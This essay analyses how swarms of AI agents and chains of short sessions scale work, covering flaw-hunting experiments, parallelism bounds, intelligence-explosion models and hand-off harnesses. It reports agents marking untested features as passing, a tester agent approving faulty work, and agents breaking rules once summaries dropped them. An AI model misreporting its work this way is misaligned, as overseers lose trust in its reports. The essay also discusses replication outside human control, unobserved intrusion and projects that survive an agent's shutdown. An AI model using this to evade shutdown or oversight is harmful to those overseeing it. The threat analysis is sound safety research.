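Copies are more useful when each searches a different place. In August 2026 Anthropic reported two ways of using its model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in open-source software. In the simple version, separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code. They found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

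In the other version, 45 agents received identical instructions to search 15 software projects for flaws. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. This group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens.

The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about 3, but much of the difference comes from where they looked. Roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core code that the separate agents were assigned. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two approaches found a comparable number of flaws per token. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that coordination helps, and better evidence that many agents can do this kind of work with little or no coordination. The group's total also depends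 on the judgment of the arbiter, which was an AI agent.

The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the separate agents found nine that the much larger search missed. The group also kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. In repeated attempts at one task, the second fifty copies add little, but in a search for many flaws every new find counts, so the total can grow in proportion to the number of copies until they have found all the flaws they can.

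### Which dangerous projects are wide searches

A wide search has many places to look, each small enough for one agent, and its finds are easy to confirm. It is also still useful when some pieces fail. If an agent succeeds on 96% of one-hour pieces, a search of 2,000 pieces misses about 80 and completes the rest, while a program with 80 broken parts out of 2,000 probably doesn't run. METR's metric leaves out this kind of divisible work, so we can infer little from a short horizon about how well an agent would do it.

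Finding software flaws is the clearest dangerous example. Another is breaking into any one poorly defended system among thousands, since the attacker needs only one success and can easily recognize it. Parts of AI research also qualify, such as trying many small changes to a program that a benchmark scores automatically.

Repeated attempts on a live system also give defenders more chances to notice, which the formula leaves out. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of alerting somebody. Over twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88%, and the chance of at least one alert is 64%. An agent searching its own copy of the source code doesn't run this risk, so I worry most about searches that defenders can't observe.

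Breaking into one *particular* well-defended network is much less like a wide search, because what the intruder can try next depends on what the last step uncovered. Kwa and colleagues' two examples, developing weapons of mass destruction and replicating outside human control, combine both kinds of work. Many copies could look for a computer to run on, but staying in operation for months while people try to shut the system down is a task whose steps depend on earlier ones. Copies could also propose many weapon designs, but testing one takes slow physical work that more proposals wouldn't speed up.

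## Dependencies between steps and the limit on parallel work

A second round of weapon designs has to wait for the tests of the first. Most projects contain steps like this, which can't start until others have finished. Computer scientists draw such a project as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that need its result. A table can hold the same information, as for this small software project:

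| Step | Hours | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| A. Design | 4 | nothing |
| B. Database | 10 | A |
| C. Interface | 8 | A |
| D. Manual | 6 | A |
| E. Assembly | 5 | B and C |
| F. Final test | 3 | E |

The work, *W*, is the total labour over all the steps, here 36 hours. The span, *S*, is the time taken by the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before. In this project the chain runs from the design through the database and the assembly to the final test, and takes 22 hours. Two people can finish in 22 hours if one follows the chain while the other writes the interface and the manual. A third person would not shorten the project, because the chain would still take 22 hours.

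### Bounds on the completion time

For *P* workers of equal speed, the completion time *T* lies between two bounds:

$$\max\left(\frac{W}{P},\ S\right)\ \le\ T\ \le\ \frac{W-S}{P}+S$$

The lower bound holds because *P* workers can do at most *P* hours of work per hour, and because nobody can finish the longest chain in less than *S* hours. The upper bound, named after the computer scientist Richard Brent, applies to any schedule that never leaves a worker idle while a step is ready to start. A worker is then idle only when every available step is already under way, which means the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. So there are at most *S* hours during which any worker is idle. At worst, one worker works alone for all of those hours, and all *P* workers share the other *W* − *S* hours of work.

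Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, describes the same limit with a single number. If a share *s* of a job has to run serially, then *P* workers make it faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/P}$$

which never exceeds 1/*s*. Khailo (2026), in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, applies the law to coding agents: a job with a 5% serial share can never run more than 20 times faster. Setting *s* equal to *S*/*W* turns Amdahl's formula into Brent's upper bound. Amdahl assumed that everyone else stands idle while the serial part runs. In a graph, others can often work alongside the chain, so a project may finish sooner than Amdahl's law predicts, though never in less than *S*.

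Suppose the 2,000-hour project has a longest chain of 200 hours.

| Copies at human speed | Elapsed hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 200–380 |
| 100 | 200–218 |
| 1,000 | 200–202 |

The project takes at least 200 hours, however many copies work on it. A hundred copies would be idle at least 90% of the time, because they could do 20,000 hours of work in 200 hours and the project contains only 2,000.

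These bounds are optimistic because they assume that every step succeeds, the graph is known in advance, and the workers lose no time communicating.

### Fast copies

A faster agent shortens the chain itself, but not the time spent waiting. If the 200-hour chain consists of 150 hours of thinking and 50 of waiting, an agent with 20 times human speed finishes it in 7.5 + 50 = 57.5 hours. If the whole project has 1,600 hours of thinking and 400 of waiting, Brent's bound gives about 62 hours for a hundred fast copies.

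| Serial speed | One copy | 100 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 200–218 | 200 |
| 20 | 480 | 58–62 | 57.5 |
| No limit | 400 | 50–54 | 50 |

With a hundred copies and a 20-fold speedup, the project finishes at least 32 times faster than with one expert, a much larger gain than either gives alone. The copies work on independent steps at the same time, and the speedup shortens the chain of steps that must be done in order, but neither reduces the 50 hours of waiting.

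Speed can also change which chain is the longest. A side chain with 20 hours of thinking and 100 of waiting doesn't delay the project at human speed, because it takes 120 hours and the main chain takes 200. At 20 times human speed, the side chain still takes 101 hours and delays the whole project. So anyone estimating how fast a team of agents could finish has to look for the chain with the most waiting, which may be a minor part of the human plan.

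### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The span explains part of this, since some tasks take the same time however many people are assigned to them. Brooks also pointed out that newcomers need training and larger teams need more communication, which the bounds leave out.

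Training a new member slows a human team because the newcomer produces little at first and an experienced colleague has to stop work to teach. AI copies avoid most of this delay. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that new instances can begin with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without onboarding. METR found that contractors were much slower than the people who maintained the code, and a copy of an instance that already knows a project would start with the maintainers' advantage. But the copy inherits only what fits in the context, so on a large project it still has to read the rest.

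Communication is harder to dismiss. If everyone in a team of *n* has to keep in touch with everyone else, the number of links is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 6 for a team of four, 28 for eight and 4,950 for a hundred. Suppose each worker spends 1% of the day on each colleague. Useful output then peaks at about 50 workers, who together do as much as 25 undisturbed ones. A hundred workers would spend 99% of their time communicating and do the work of one.

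Human organisations reduce the number of communication links by limiting who talks to whom, and agents can do the same. With an orchestrator (an instance that splits the project, assigns the parts and combines the results), a team of *n* other instances needs only *n* links. But the orchestrator's work can then become part of the chain of steps that must happen in sequence. If each piece takes an instance one hour to complete and the orchestrator six minutes to check, the orchestrator can keep up with at most ten instances.

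Khailo, a programmer, was probably in that position. Working with about four agents raised Khailo's output from 14,000 lines of code a month to more than 70,000. With eight agents, Khailo puts the figure at about 67,000. This is a single programmer's experience, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. A limit of this kind also comes from the human supervisor, so it is weak evidence about teams of agents that supervise themselves.

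In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected managers to organise their agents as carefully as they would build a company, but now thinks that models can learn to organise the work themselves. This makes the communication overhead easier to manage but does not remove it. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* reports that, on software benchmarks, extra agents rarely help once a model's ability passes a certain threshold.

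Dependencies slow parallel work least when the parts need little information from each other. Epoch AI describes one such case, in which Anthropic's research assistant cut the time for complex queries by up to 90% by having several agents search for different things at once. Parallel work cannot finish faster than its longest chain of dependent steps, so where the cut reached 90%, that chain took at most a tenth of the original running time. Epoch AI expects most economically relevant tasks to divide into parts with little shared context, but calls the actual share of such tasks an open problem.

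### Experiments as the chain in AI research

AI research matters more than most projects here, because a large speedup in it would bring more capable models sooner. The order of its steps is also easy to see, since a researcher trains a model, looks at the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. Trammell calls this serial depth. More chips allow more experiments at once, but part of each training run consists of computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and only technical advances such as faster chips shorten that part.

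*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates research as a graph of about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step changes an earlier training recipe or merges several. Chai fitted the pattern of links between steps to two real searches by AI agents, one for a way to train language models and one for a way to train image generators. In the simulation, a step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as the first step. With these settings, the total work is roughly 30 times the span, which is the time needed to complete the longest chain of dependent steps. No number of agents could therefore finish the whole graph more than about 30 times faster than one agent.

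A search only has to find the best recipe, so it doesn't have to finish the whole graph. But in the two real searches the best recipe lay 94% and 92% of the way down the graph, so agents had to build on earlier improvements and could not have found it by trying many variants of the starting recipe at once. A researcher with better judgment might have reached the same recipe in fewer rounds, which would shorten the chain in a way that extra copies and faster agents can't.

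### Returns to more researchers

Economists usually describe the limit on parallel research with an exponent instead of a graph. In the standard model,

$$g_A=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of the technology level *A*, *R* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent *λ* measures how well researchers work in parallel: at *λ* = 1, ten times as many make progress ten times as fast, and at 0.5 only about three times as fast. Some of them duplicate each other's work, which is why economists call *λ* the "stepping on toes" parameter.

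*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With this *λ*, ten times as many researchers make progress 5.6 times as fast. The best available figure for AI agents is a little lower. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that ten times as many agents achieve three to five times as much, which puts *λ* between about 0.5 and 0.7. In Ord's example, four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, but in theory they could reach it in half the time. Ord had hoped for a lower *λ*, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

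An intelligence explosion also depends on the other exponent. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers. Then *R* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power *λ* − *β*. The growth rate therefore rises as technology improves if *λ* is greater than *β*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses this condition as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, greater than 1, and stresses that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get. The figures for the whole economy give a ratio of only 0.31, but software may behave very differently.

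A constant *λ* conflicts with the span, because the formula then implies that a large enough staff could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory within ten minutes, because somebody has to find each improvement, build it and test it before the next round.

In Amdahl's law, the exponent falls as the team grows. With a tenth of the work on the chain, as in the 2,000-hour project, going from one copy to 10 makes the project 5.3 times faster (*λ* = 0.72). Going from 10 to 100 makes it another 1.7 times faster (*λ* = 0.24), and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 8%. An exponent measured on small teams would greatly overstate what a very large team gains on one project. A whole research field can make better use of extra researchers than a single project can, because they can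 start other projects, but they presumably begin with the ones that divide most easily. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions the same possibility.

Trammell instead treats the ability to divide and recombine research as a separate technology. The usable amount of research is then the smaller of the number of researchers and the number that current methods can keep usefully busy. If those methods improve as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard prediction holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they only keep up with ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

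Nobody knows which of these applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period.

### The slow corporation

A thought experiment from 2025 approaches the question from the other direction. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask readers to imagine three AI companies with the same total amount of computation, measured in years of work by one H100 chip:

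| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median | today's mix | world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a human. One calendar year is 50 years of subjective time for them.

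Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in a year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of that year. If cutting labour slows progress that much, adding labour on a similar scale should speed it up about as much, unless today's companies happen to be at a special point. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20.

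The comparison allows for diminishing returns to staff by giving SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's employees and AutomatedCorp 50 times as many. These ratios are about right if *λ* is 0.7 below 4,000 people and 0.3 above. Amdahl's law produces a similar fall in the exponent.

The 50-year span is a more serious problem for the analogy. It would apparently let AutomatedCorp run a training job that takes five years. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this advantage, because the real company has one calendar year and would have to spread the job over more chips. But ignoring the advantage doesn't shorten the training runs. When thinking speeds up 50-fold and waiting doesn't speed up, a chain of research runs 20 times faster only if waiting makes up no more than about 3% of it. Waiting makes up a quarter of the chain in the 2,000-hour project, so that chain would run only 3.8 times faster.

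Reaching 20 therefore depends on AutomatedCorp's researchers choosing a different chain. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that by then better algorithms let experiments run on much less compute. A hundred H100s might train a model with roughly GPT-4's abilities in a week. Better researchers would also need fewer experiments to learn the same thing.

### Whether compute is the bottleneck

The dispute over the slow corporation is mainly about whether much smaller experiments would still be useful. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that research depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the largest models. A million experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might have revealed nothing about tool use or training from human feedback, because models that small were not capable enough. A company with far more researchers but the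 same chips could not run more of the large experiments.

Greenblatt replied that results from small experiments probably carry over reasonably well. Even if they didn't, a company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments at close to its full size. Using about 1,000 times less training compute would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would soon recover if it were moving 20 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network. If progress required a narrow balance between people and chips, it should have slowed as that balance shifted. The commenter answered that experiments had grown along with the available compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments had changed much less.

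On balance, evidence from AI companies suggests some kind of bottleneck. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that the company's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens measured labour and experiments measured progress, *λ* would be about 0.1. Neither is a good measure, because many of the tokens may have gone into other work and better-chosen experiments contribute more to progress.

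METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the overall effect. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

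Neither figure is a test of AutomatedCorp, because people still do part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how this alone can slow progress. As automated tasks get faster, the tasks that only humans can do take up a growing share of the effective cost, and growth slows if the proportion of such tasks shrinks too slowly. This is Amdahl's law applied to kinds of work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that labour accounts for only part of research, so research output rises by less than labour speeds up.

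The argument that compute is a bottleneck is therefore stronger today than it would be under full automation. Removing the last human steps could suddenly increase speed, but training runs would still take time, and a 20-fold speedup would require them to take very little.

### Naam's case against agent swarms

Naam, who also criticised extrapolations of METR's chart, accepts that swarms of agents solve many problems faster. On harder problems, however, Naam argues that the measured gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, while models of an intelligence explosion assume that they continue. If Naam is right, even millions or billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes a similar pattern over time, in which each generation of agents advances research but soon hits diminishing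 returns, and further progress requires a stronger model.

The bounds on speed are stricter than Naam's. A billion copies would finish the 2,000-hour project no sooner than a few thousand would. Growth models that apply a constant exponent to populations of that size need some justification for the assumption that the supply of parallel work will keep up, and Naam is right that they usually lack one.

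The work and span bounds assume that every step succeeds, so they don't settle whether a team can solve problems that its members can't. That depends largely on whether the agents share results. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each copy has a 50% chance at each step, and everyone can recognise success. With ten independent copies, the chance that at least one gets through all ten steps is about 1%, and even with a thousand it is only 62%. If ten copies share every success, so that they all continue from the work of the first copy to pass each step, the chance is 99%.

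Something like this happens in practice. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared a directory and had no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team did as well as four times as many independent agents, and its advantage grew with team size. Teams reliably solved a task that no single agent could. A team of four also compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best of four independent agents.

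These results contradict the strongest reading of Naam's argument, that more agents add only speed, but they don't show that the gains continue to a million agents. Park and colleagues tested teams of up to 33 agents on the puzzles, and even the best result was only about 8% of the tasks solved. Independent agents could do better than teams when compute was scarce or when progress had no clear measure, and conceptual breakthroughs in research rarely have one.

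Naam's conclusion also matters less for dangerous autonomy than for superintelligence. A group can finish a long project made of ordinary steps without solving anything harder than its members can. It needs enough parallel work, short waits and a way to complete the chain of dependent steps. In the 2,000-hour project, that chain contains 200 hours of expert work, five times the agent's 40-hour horizon, so an agent working through it alone would have about a 20% chance of success. Additional copies can do the work outside the chain, but instances still have to hand the chain from one to the next.

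## Short sessions in sequence: passing a project on through notes and files

An agent with a 40-hour horizon can do part of a 200-hour chain, record where the project stands and stop, and a fresh instance can continue from the record. Each instance's stretch of work is a session, and a hand-off is the transfer of the project's state to the next session through notes, files or messages. How far a series of sessions can extend a horizon depends on how much time the hand-offs take and how much information they lose.

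### The session loop

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared a long AI project to one where engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. In Anthropic's set-up, the first instance prepares the project for the rest. It writes a progress file, a list of required features and a script that starts the software, and saves them in Git, which keeps every saved version of the code with a note on what changed. For a copy of the claude.ai chat website, the first instance listed more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marked them all as failing.

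Every later instance goes through the same loop:

1. Read the progress file and the history of changes.
2. Choose a feature that is still marked as failing.
3. Build it and run its test.
4. Save the working code in Git with a note on what changed.
5. Mark the feature as passing, update the progress file and stop.

The tests show a new instance whether the software works, and version control lets it undo a bad change. Each instance has to leave the code tidy enough for the next one to start on a new feature without cleaning up first. Without this structure, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole website at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next instance then had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic software working again.

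A project kept in files can also survive the loss of the instance working on it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a full log of each session outside the model's context. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event. This helps customers, but it also means that stopping a dangerous agent may not stop its project unless whoever shuts it down also secures the files.

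### Single runs that are already chains

Many long runs that look like the work of one agent already contain hand-offs. When the context is nearly full, the harness prompts the model to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all do this automatically, and that each new summary builds on the last. In *RECAP* (2026), the model is instructed to write the summary "for another agent". A horizon measured on such a harness already includes some of the benefit of hand-offs, so adding the full benefit would count that part twice.

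Writing each summary from the full record would avoid summaries of summaries, but it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Codex instead shows users a warning that repeated summarising can make the model less accurate.

Even a single summary can lose a lot of information. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's summarising service and told it that they would later ask only whether a given item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, did much better in the same space. Although few projects depend on 15,000 arbitrary items, many depend on a few details that looked unimportant when the model wrote the summary.

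### What hand-offs cost

Suppose every new instance needs two hours, in human expert time, to read its way into the 2,000-hour project. A 40-hour session then has 38 hours left for new work, a loss of 5%. A four-hour session loses half its time, and a two-hour session ends just as the instance finishes reading. If *H* is the work in the project, *L* the length of a session and *r* the reading time, the total is

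$$T=\frac{H\,L}{L-r}$$

Long sessions waste less time on reading but fail more often. The last column of the table adds the time spent repeating failed sessions. It uses the success rates from METR's curve for an agent with a 40-hour horizon and counts the reading as part of each session's task.

| Session length (hours) | Lost to reading | Total hours if no session fails | Total hours with failed sessions repeated |
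|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 2,105 | about 4,200 |
| 20 | 10% | 2,222 | about 3,400 |
| 10 | 20% | 2,500 | about 3,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 4,000 | about 4,600 |
| 3 | 67% | 6,000 | about 6,600 |

The best session length here is around ten hours, a quarter of the agent's horizon. The project then takes about 3,300 hours of work, compared with 66,000 for the 33 attempts the agent would need without hand-offs. It takes less work because each hand-off saves progress, so a failure loses one session's work instead of the whole project's.

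These totals assume that a test catches every failed session, that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, and that somebody has split the work into 250 pieces that can be tested separately. Without the test, hand-offs would achieve very little, because at a success rate of about 77% per session, the chance that 250 sessions in a row all succeed is practically zero.

Hand-offs also lose information. Suppose a fact exists only in the running summary and has a 98% chance of surviving each hand-off. After the 49 hand-offs between 50 sessions, about 37% of such facts remain (0.98^49). With 250 sessions, fewer than 1% do. A fact in a file that no instance rewrites avoids this loss, as long as later instances read the file.

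### Ought's relay experiments

People tried an extreme version of this before language-model agents existed. Ought, a research lab, studied whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, self-contained parts. In autumn 2018 it ran a game called Relay, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris. Volunteers worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require some mathematics and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

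*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The result is weaker evidence against relay work than it seems, because each puzzle got little time. Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, or about seven per puzzle, so the average puzzle received only 70 minutes of work, including all the reading.

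The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but a one-line bug stayed in the code until the end because nobody could find it in a ten-minute turn. One player later described spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document that had no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific job that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

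Ought noticed that players did better when they spent part of their turn setting up the next player's, wrote tests for parts of the problem and kept a task list. Anthropic's harness uses similar methods. But players needed several games to learn to leave the project in good order instead of making as much progress as they could themselves. Some could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it is hard to know how many failures the hand-offs caused. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person.

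AI agents have two advantages over Ought's volunteers: they read faster, and their sessions can be much longer than the time they need for reading. Greenblatt thinks they are already extremely good at absorbing a complicated situation if it is written down reasonably clearly, and that they may soon be better than people at leaving notes for other instances and picking up a project from limited context. If so, the human results understate what agents working in sequence can do. However, faster reading doesn't recover anything the previous instance left out.

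### Long contexts and fresh sessions compared

Models usually perform worse as their context fills up, so a fresh start can help even when there is room left. Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrapped up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Starting a new instance with a structured hand-off fixed this "context anxiety", but summarising the conversation did not. The problem disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped the fresh starts from its harness. The value of a hand-off can therefore vary between models.

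*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent loses when it works with a short context. To compact the context, the method keeps the task description and the latest steps in full, shortens the model's earlier reasoning and deletes long outputs, without writing summaries. If the deleted output was the contents of a file, the agent can open the file again. Each new compaction discards what the previous one kept. The table gives the share of command-line tasks that Kimi K2.6 completed and the cost per task.

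| Context limit (tokens) | Ordinary summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 58.4% ($0.24) | 61.4% ($0.24) |
| 16,000 | 55.5% ($0.26) | 61.4% ($0.19) |
| 8,000 | 43.0% ($0.60) | 50.0% ($0.25) |

With its full context, the model completed 59.2% of tasks, at $0.40 per task. CliffCompaction's two-point gain is within the variation between runs. The stronger result is that the agent did no worse with a 16,000-token context, at half the cost. With ordinary summaries, the model did steadily worse as the context limit shrank and it had to summarise more often.

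The same method kept working in runs of more than a million tokens. On a benchmark of GPU code, the agent's programs ran 2.23 times faster than the originals by step 200 and 3.58 times faster by step 400, though the agent had long since discarded its early history. This kind of task suits hand-offs unusually well, because the current code contains most of what the next session needs and a timer can measure any improvement.

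Summaries still seem better than no compaction. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested the same agent on real bug reports with and without summaries. In 102 pairs of long runs, the agent solved 54 with summaries and 42 without. The estimated gain was 12 percentage points, with an interval from about 2 to 23, so its size is very uncertain. Short runs showed no clear difference.

Dividing the work into subtasks adds a little more. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 104 everyday jobs, such as researching a topic and producing a report. It scored 0.771 out of 1 when it worked straight through, 0.804 with either subtasks or a final check against the original request alone, and 0.821 with both. Using both took almost twice as long. All the versions kept a compressed memory of earlier work, because without one the agent ran out of context or lost its place and could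 not finish.

Anthropic's own comparison shows a larger effect but is much less controlled. Anthropic asked for a program for making retro video games, once from Opus 4.5 alone and once from a harness with separate agents for planning, building and testing. The lone agent's games didn't respond to the player's input, while those from the harness were playable. But the harness cost more than 20 times as much, enough to pay for 20 attempts by the lone agent. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic stopped dividing the build into one-feature stages but kept the planner and the tester.

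### What still goes wrong

In Anthropic's earlier experiments, a late instance would often see that much of the software existed and declare the job done. The list of failing features guards against this, but the list can be wrong because the instances themselves mark features as passing. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's guidance, notes that agents often marked features as complete without testing them from end to end. If all 200 features on a list are marked as passing and 2% of those marks are wrong, later instances will build on four broken features.

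Using a separate agent as the tester helps, because agents tend to praise their own work. Anthropic still needed several rounds of adjustment to make the testing reliable. In early runs, the tester found real faults but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

An agent can also lose track of its goal. Zheng and colleagues describe one that researches a topic and has forgotten an early formatting requirement by the time it edits the document. The usual remedy is to keep the original request word for word through every hand-off, as *AutoCompact* (2026) and CliffCompaction do, but this does not protect rules that arrive later. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that agents obeyed standing rules while the rules were in context but broke them after a summary left them out. Keeping the rules in context, which took about 47 tokens, restored compliance.

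Missing reasons are harder to fix. Code shows what an earlier instance decided but not which alternatives it tried or why it rejected them, so a later instance may repeat a failed experiment or undo a deliberate choice. Anthropic's full session log preserves this information, but an instance will search for it only if it detects that something is missing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a mostly correct summary makes such a search less likely, because the model treats the summary as complete and doesn't go back to the files. In 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming", which *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled review of past sessions that picks out recurring mistakes and updates the memory for later sessions. Dreaming may save some of what an instance learns before its session ends.

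The missing reasons matter most in work like METR's example of debugging a complex system. A series of short sessions can pass on a half-built website through its code and tests. In a long debugging job, though, much of the progress consists of ruling out explanations, and the next instance has that information only if an earlier one wrote it down.

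## Very small steps with voting and checks

A ten-hour session can contain many mistakes, and the next session needs a good test to find them. An instance that makes one tiny decision and then stops has fewer chances to make a mistake, and its answer is short enough that other instances can make the same decision and compare results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version of this approach. Its system, MAKER, completed a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using a small model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong.

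### How MAKER works

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg as a spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, reports that single reasoning models in earlier tests failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

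It repeats the same procedure for every move:

1. Give a fresh instance the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. Ask for the next move and the position that results from it.
3. Discard the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. Repeat with new instances until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then pass its position on to the next move.

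Under this strategy, an instance moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. No instance has to plan ahead or remember anything.

### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the swapped one. This holds for every such sequence, so it also gives the odds that the vote picks the right answer. As a probability,

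$$P_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

All *s* steps have to be right, so

$$P_{\text{task}}=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

With *p* = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, the formulas give these results:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of finishing without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
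| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong step 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, to finish a long task with probability *t*, the required lead is approximately

$$k\approx\frac{\ln s-\ln\ln(1/t)}{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. The length *s* appears only inside a logarithm. The total number of votes is about *sk*/(2*p* − 1), so the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

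Accuracy per step affects the number of votes needed much more. For a 95% chance of finishing the million steps, a model that is right 99% of the time needs about four votes per step. At 90% it needs about ten, and at 60% about 210.

Voting does harm when *p* is below 50%. If *p* = 0.4, the vote picks the right answer 23% of the time with a lead of three and less than 2% of the time with a lead of ten. Models fall below 50% on many hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on a set of difficult science problems and found that majority voting backfired on 57% of the problems for one family and 66% for the other.

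### The million-step run

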